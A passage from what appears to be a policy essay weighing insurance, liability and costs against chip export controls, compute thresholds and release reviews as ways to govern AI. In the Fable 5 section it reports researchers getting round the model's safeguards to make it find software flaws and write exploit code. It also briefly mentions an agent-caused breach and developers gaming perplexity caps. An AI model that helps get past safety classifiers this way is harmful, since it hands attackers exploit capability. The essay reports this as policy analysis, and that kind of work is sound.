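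Air Canada and United withdrew in 1972. United said the aircraft did not suit its route planning (The Press, *Concorde refused*, 1972). Pan Am cancelled on 31 January 1973, and TWA, American, Continental and Lufthansa followed by the end of April. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* gives the figures Pan Am's managers were looking at. The table adds a 1972 estimate of Concorde's operating costs and the 747's 1971 costs.

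| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in early 1973 | $46 million | $25 million |
| Seats | 108 to 128 | 375 |
| Price per seat | $360,000 to $430,000 | $67,000 |
| Fuel per passenger | Two to three times the 747's | |
| Operating cost per seat, London to New York | $137 | $73 |
| Time from New York to Paris | 4 hours | 7 hours |

Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20% more than the first-class fare, which was $888 for a return trip between New York and Paris. The airline's planners doubted that many passengers would pay up to $178 extra to save six hours. Pan Am was also short of money. It had lost $150 million since 1968 and had just renegotiated its bank loans.

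Asad Nasr, the general manager of Middle East Airlines, was more hopeful. He thought Concorde could make a profit between Beirut and New York with 52% of its seats sold at first-class fares, and that economy passengers whose time was worth $25 an hour would pay those fares to save six hours. But he wanted other airlines to try the aircraft first, and Middle East Airlines never bought one.

The London Review of Books' *Love that Bird* calls the soaring cost of fuel in the year of the oil shock the last straw for the airlines with options. But the embargo began in October 1973, months after the largest American customers had withdrawn. Pan Am did expect fuel to become much more expensive, so that forecast may explain part of what the article attributes to the shock.

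On 1 February 1973 Michael Heseltine, Britain's aerospace minister, told Parliament that people had never turned down a chance to go faster. He cited Iran Air and China as Concorde buyers who disagreed with the Americans (Hansard, 1973). Hugh Jenkins, an opposition MP, replied that the Americans' commercial reasoning would probably persuade anyone else who studied the aircraft. Iran and China had both cancelled by 1980.

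The manufacturers needed at least 150 sales to break even. They built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and 14 entered airline service, seven each with the British and French national airlines. *Concorde History* reports that the two airlines bought nine and received the other five for a token franc or pound, because nobody else wanted them. The two governments recovered £278 million of the £654 million that the production aircraft cost, and never recovered the cost of development.

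Pan Am seems to have underestimated the demand from business travellers. In the 1980s British Airways set fares 10 to 15% above subsonic first class and filled about 80% of the seats. Its Concordes earned more than £500 million in profit over the next twenty years. But taxpayers had paid for most of the fleet, and about seven aircraft were enough to serve that market. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003.

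### Bans on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a sonic boom that people hear on the ground. On 27 March 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, starting in April. AFP's *Les États-Unis interdisent le survol de leur territoire par des avions civils* (1973) reported that the prospect of a ban had not influenced Pan Am or TWA, because they had planned to fly Concorde across the Atlantic. The Press' *No Concorde purchase* (1973) reported that Continental also said the ban was not a factor.

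Continental's denial is harder to accept, because it said it could not use Concorde's speed effectively on its existing routes, and the long-expected ban would have been one reason. From December 1978 Braniff flew Concorde between Dallas and Washington below the speed of sound. It usually sold fewer than half the seats and gave up in May 1980. The ban therefore removed a large market that might have paid for a cheaper successor, though it probably didn't drive away the transatlantic airlines.

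In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and write a noise standard for supersonic aircraft, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Lead the World* (2025). The order gave the agency 180 days, but a year later the repeal was still a proposal. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) describes a proposed noise standard and says a second rule will follow. Congress is also considering a bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

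Boom Supersonic is designing an airliner called Overture, with 64 to 80 seats and a cruising speed 1.7 times that of sound. In January 2025 its small test aircraft flew supersonically three times without an audible boom on the ground. Particle's *Trump Directs FAA to Repeal Overland Supersonic Flight Ban* reports advance orders from American, United and Japan Airlines. All three once held options on Concorde but never bought it, so the orders are weak evidence that they will buy Overture. Quieter flight would benefit people on the ground, but the airlines would still have to cover the cost of each seat.

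### Why fast cars came back

American carmakers began selling high-output V8 engines again in the early 1980s. By the mid-1980s, electronic fuel injection and computerised engine controls had improved both power and fuel economy. Buyers had held performance down for about ten years, until these technologies let them have a fast car without the fuel bill of 1974. Carmakers could also sell fast cars without breaking the emissions rules. IIHS's *Status Report* (2016) warned that rising horsepower was pushing up vehicle speeds.

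### Whether AI buyers could do the same

Owners of powerful cars paid higher insurance premiums every year, and an airline would have paid for Concorde's fuel on every flight. Both kinds of buyer also had a cheaper substitute that met most of their needs. A Ford Maverick would get its owner to work, and a 747 would cross the Atlantic the same day. AI buyers are in a similar position, since they pay for every token and can send routine work to a cheaper model.

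But the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Concorde's price, by contrast, rose from a target of about $20 million in 1963 to $46 million ten years later.

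The cost of AI performance falls at an uncertain rate that changes with time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for being first. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the method and the level of performance.

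If a tax or surcharge tripled the cost of using AI, buyers could get the same capability at the old price within about five months at the 13-fold rate, or within nine months at the 4.7-fold rate. These figures apply to a fixed level of performance, so a company that always wants the newest model still faces the kind of bill that led Uber to cap its spending.

Cheap substitutes affect AI developers differently than they affected carmakers. Ford could stop competing on power, and its 1974 Mustang had no V8. An AI developer has more trouble leaving its models as they are. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer's own graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A developer that stops improving its models will therefore soon be selling something customers can run at home, so Epoch AI expects developers to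 face pressure to keep building better ones.

Charges for risk could last longer than high running costs, because the harm an AI system might do does not shrink when tokens get cheaper. Even if both models were free, the firm choosing between an agent and a drafting system would still pick the drafting system if the agent's premium were at least $80,000 higher. Such a premium would be the closest match to the surcharge on a muscle car. But AI insurers do not appear to price general capability, whereas car insurers could look up the size of an engine and compare their claims on fast and slow cars.

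Cheaper models also make some safeguards cheaper. With mistakes costing $150 each, the wholesaler's refund agent cost $2.10 a claim alone and $2.20 with checks. If model costs fall 13-fold and nothing else changes, the agent costs $1.55 alone and $1.09 with checks. Having a clerk approve every draft still costs $2.05, because the clerk's pay has not fallen. The wholesaler would then add the checks without any rule or surcharge, and would have even less reason to reduce the agent's autonomy or buy a weaker model.

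## Compared with controls on chips, training and release

As AI gets cheaper, a surcharge that changes buyers' choices this year may not matter to them next year. Governments and developers can instead act on supply by controlling who gets chips, what obligations a developer has to the public after a large training run, or which finished models it may release. American and European authorities were using all three controls by December 2026, though none of them limited the capability of models American developers could train.

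### Why governments start with computing power

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model almost for free, but a chip is a physical object. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used that difference to make the fullest case for governing AI through compute. They credit T. Hwang as among the first to notice its importance, in 2018.

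The argument for controlling chips rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip. It is quantifiable, because a developer can count and report the arithmetic operations in a training run. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits. By regulating those companies, a government can affect every developer that needs their chips without inspecting any models.

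Sastry and colleagues also listed what could weaken such controls. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. A specialised model, such as one for military use, can be dangerous without much compute. Controls also give companies a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or develop their own supply. Since 2024, better algorithms and evasion have caused regulators the most visible trouble.

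### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing worldwide and covered the weights of certain models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

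Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could still rent access to them. A data centre in Singapore could import the chips and sell their use over the internet to a developer in Shanghai. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, as suspected of doing this.

BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

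Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, and frontier developers passed training runs of that size years ago. A Chinese customer could therefore still run models and train modest ones within the limit. BIS counts data centres together if they work as one network, but a customer could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model across them would be difficult.

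The rule also covers chips after export, so a data centre needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centres already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for buyers with an American parent company. It also formally abolished the Biden-era control on model weights.

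It is hard to tell how much the chip controls have achieved. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months, although Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* had reported in July that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important benchmarks. The gap might have been smaller without the controls. Chinese developers also rented chips, so the controls never fully constrained them. The controls do not slow American developers, who may even find chips easier to get.

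### Duties that depend on the size of a training run

Three laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which developers owe the public extra care.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
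| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Models above 10^26 operations from developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

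The formula Hao and Merrill use for training compute gives about 10^26 operations for a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. A developer knows this number before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model can do until people test it. Compute is therefore a convenient way to identify models that deserve attention.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the most capable models over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Hao and Merrill take from Epoch AI, then a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 will need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. It will then fall below California's threshold despite being just as capable, and after about two years it will fall below the European one as well. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers and gain much of its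 ability with far fewer operations. Training budgets also keep growing, so the thresholds cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. Raising the thresholds would exclude those models, but it would also exempt more of the highly capable ones.

Like most purchasing rules, these laws call for safeguards and disclosure. A developer that publishes its framework and reports its incidents may train a model of any size.

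### Mythos, Fable and the power to stop a release

The US government's most forceful supply-side control applied to finished models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new frontier model before sharing it with trusted partners. Since the public usually gets a model after the partners do, ordinary customers may wait longer. Classified tests determine which models the review covers, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

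A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. It gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the ban as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

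The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government took the most capable public model off the market over a capability that buyers could get from much weaker models.

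Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The lasting effect on customers was a narrow reduction in deployed capability in the one area that worried the government.

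OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic order made the review voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own account supports its facts. The Center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

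Developers cannot easily plan around the present arrangement. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House does not intend to publish the framework for its reviews. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown hung over Anthropic's planned share sale. Investors who fear that officials may shut down a model will expect to earn less from it, so they have a reason to put less into training the next one. Buyers' rules also influence developers through expected earnings, but much more weakly. A developer in the earlier example would not accept a month's delay to keep its federal customers, while Commerce shut down Fable 5 for nearly three weeks with a single order.

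### Limits that developers agree among themselves

A developer that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals, so developers have more reason to accept limits that bind all of them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. It promises "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company's board also sets up a committee to read the internal and external auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

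The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a far more capable model in February, before its audit is finished.

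On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a cap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits would rise over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

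Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected the measure to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a cap on perplexity would not prevent such gains.

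An agreement on capability therefore probably needs several tests, some of them secret, and someone outside the companies to run them. It would also need government approval, since American competition law restricts deals in which rivals agree to hold back their products. Even so, Altman and Brockman's plan is the only one of these measures that directly targets capability.

### The customers inside the laboratories

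Developers are among the heaviest users of their own models, and outside buyers have no say over this use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to customers.

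The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about 290 times what American firms expected to spend per employee in 2026. Under Uber's rule, that researcher would exceed the monthly limit on the first day. List prices overstate OpenAI's costs, since it pays only for the computing, but they show how much the company is willing to set aside for its own use instead of selling.

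Outside demand has less effect on training when a developer also values better models for its own research. In the earlier calculation, a developer whose buyers all paid 10% less for quality cut its training bill by 19%. If a quarter of the value of a better model came from the developer's own research, the cut would be about 14%. In the short run, weaker sales might free chips for internal research. Over a longer period, the developer still has to pay for those chips, so it needs money from customers or from investors who expect customers to come.

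Supply-side controls do not cover internal use well either. The June order limited foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but left Anthropic's American staff free to use them. The White House review begins when a developer is ready to share a model. American chip controls do not limit what an American company may run in its own data centres. California's law comes closest, because it requires the largest developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state.

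Liability can also apply here, because a developer that uses its own model is a deployer. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. A win for them would give developers a financial reason to supervise models they have not released, but it would do little about a danger that stays inside the company until it is too late to sue.

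### When a charge beats a cap

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines whether a government with incomplete information should set a price and let people decide how much to do, or fix the amount. Liability and insurance premiums work like a price on using AI, while limits on chips or releases work like a fixed amount.

Applied to AI use, Weitzman's result depends on two rates. Let b be how quickly the value of one more task to the company using the AI falls as companies hand over more of them, and d how quickly the harm that one more task does to outsiders rises. If σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value of a task, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

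σ²(b − d) / 2b².

A charge is better than a cap when b is larger than d, and worse when d is larger. The more uncertain the government is about the value of AI, the more it matters to choose correctly between them.

In a hypothetical country, companies have agents do about 6 million tasks a year. The government estimates that one more task at that level is worth $4 to a company, but the true value is equally likely to be $3 or $5. The value falls by $1 for every further million tasks. Suppose first that every task does $4 of harm to other people, however many there are. A charge of $4 per task then leads companies to buy the right number in both cases, which is 7 million if tasks are worth more than estimated and 5 million if they are worth less. A cap of 6 million is wrong in both cases and costs the country an average of $500,000 a year.

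Suppose the harm from one more task is still $4 at 6 million tasks but rises by $3 with each further million, perhaps because failures become harder to contain once agents are widespread. The best amounts are 6.25 million and 5.75 million. The cap is close to both, while the charge lets use swing between 5 and 7 million, so the cap does better by $1 million a year.

Mistaken refunds resemble the first case. Ten thousand wrong refunds do about ten times as much harm as a thousand, and a wholesaler that pays for them can decide how many agents are worth running. A model that could help almost anyone shut down a hospital's computers is closer to the second case, because much of the harm becomes possible as soon as the model is available. Collecting a premium afterwards would not undo the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the charge. By Weitzman's reasoning, liability and insurance therefore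 suit most business uses, while limits on release suit a small number of dangerous capabilities.

It also assumes that the government can measure what it caps. Compute and perplexity are both proxies for capability, and developers can increase capability without changing either, so a rough charge on the right quantity may be better than a cap on a poor proxy.

### Reach, speed and precision

The two kinds of measure also differ in ways that Weitzman's formula leaves out.

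| | Demand-side levers | Supply-side controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Buyers, deployers, users and insurers | Chip makers, data centres and developers |
| Internal deployment | Through liability, if outsiders are harmed | California requires risk summaries, and export and release controls mostly miss it |
| Open-weight models | Reach companies that follow the rules, but few private users and no criminals | Chip controls may slow the training of new ones, but nothing recalls published weights |
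| Foreign buyers | Only if they do business in the country | Covered by the chip rule and the June order |
| Speed | Days for a company rule, years for a court ruling | One day for the June order, years for a statute |
| Precision | Can single out one use, such as rejecting job applicants | Usually cover every use of a model or every training run above a size |
| Information needed | What each use could harm, and whether the checks work | Numbers of chips or operations, or test results for a model |
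| Who can undo them | Each buyer or insurer, or the courts and legislatures | The agency or legislature that imposed them, or any company that leaves a voluntary accord |

CSIS argues that insurers' filings will affect how most American businesses can use AI in 2027 more than export controls or state laws will. That may well be right for a builder or an accountant, since export controls won't stop them buying chips. But insurers' decisions take effect as policies come up for renewal, and a business can still use a model without insurance, whereas no customer could use Fable 5 on 13 June.

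The June order came quickly because few people had to agree to it, and they could reverse it just as quickly. CSIS raises a related concern about insurers, who don't answer to voters or to anyone harmed by a use they decide to cover. Legislation takes longer to pass and is harder to reverse quickly, although Colorado replaced its AI law before the first version took effect.

### Where each needs the other

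Open-weight models are the hardest case for supply-side controls. When Commerce pulled Fable 5, customers could switch to another American model, but they could also download a Chinese one that no American official could withdraw. Restricting one developer can therefore move buyers towards models with fewer safeguards. Demand-side levers can reduce this shift. An insurer could refuse to cover a business that runs an untested open-weight model, and a bank's validators could reject one. These refusals would not stop a criminal, but fewer legitimate businesses would switch from a restricted model to an untested one.

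Supply-side controls can produce information that buyers lack. Under the White House accord, auditors will examine six developers from the inside and report to committees of the developers' own boards. If developers also had to show those reports to large customers and insurers, 30 banks would not each need to pay for the same test, and an insurer could charge less to cover a company that used a well-audited model.

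Training thresholds could help with compulsory insurance too. Weil wants developers of more dangerous systems to carry more cover, so someone must decide which systems those are. The number of operations used in training could guide the initial selection, as it does in California, and tests of what the model can do could then determine the amount of cover. Small, specialised models with dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold, so they would need separate tests.
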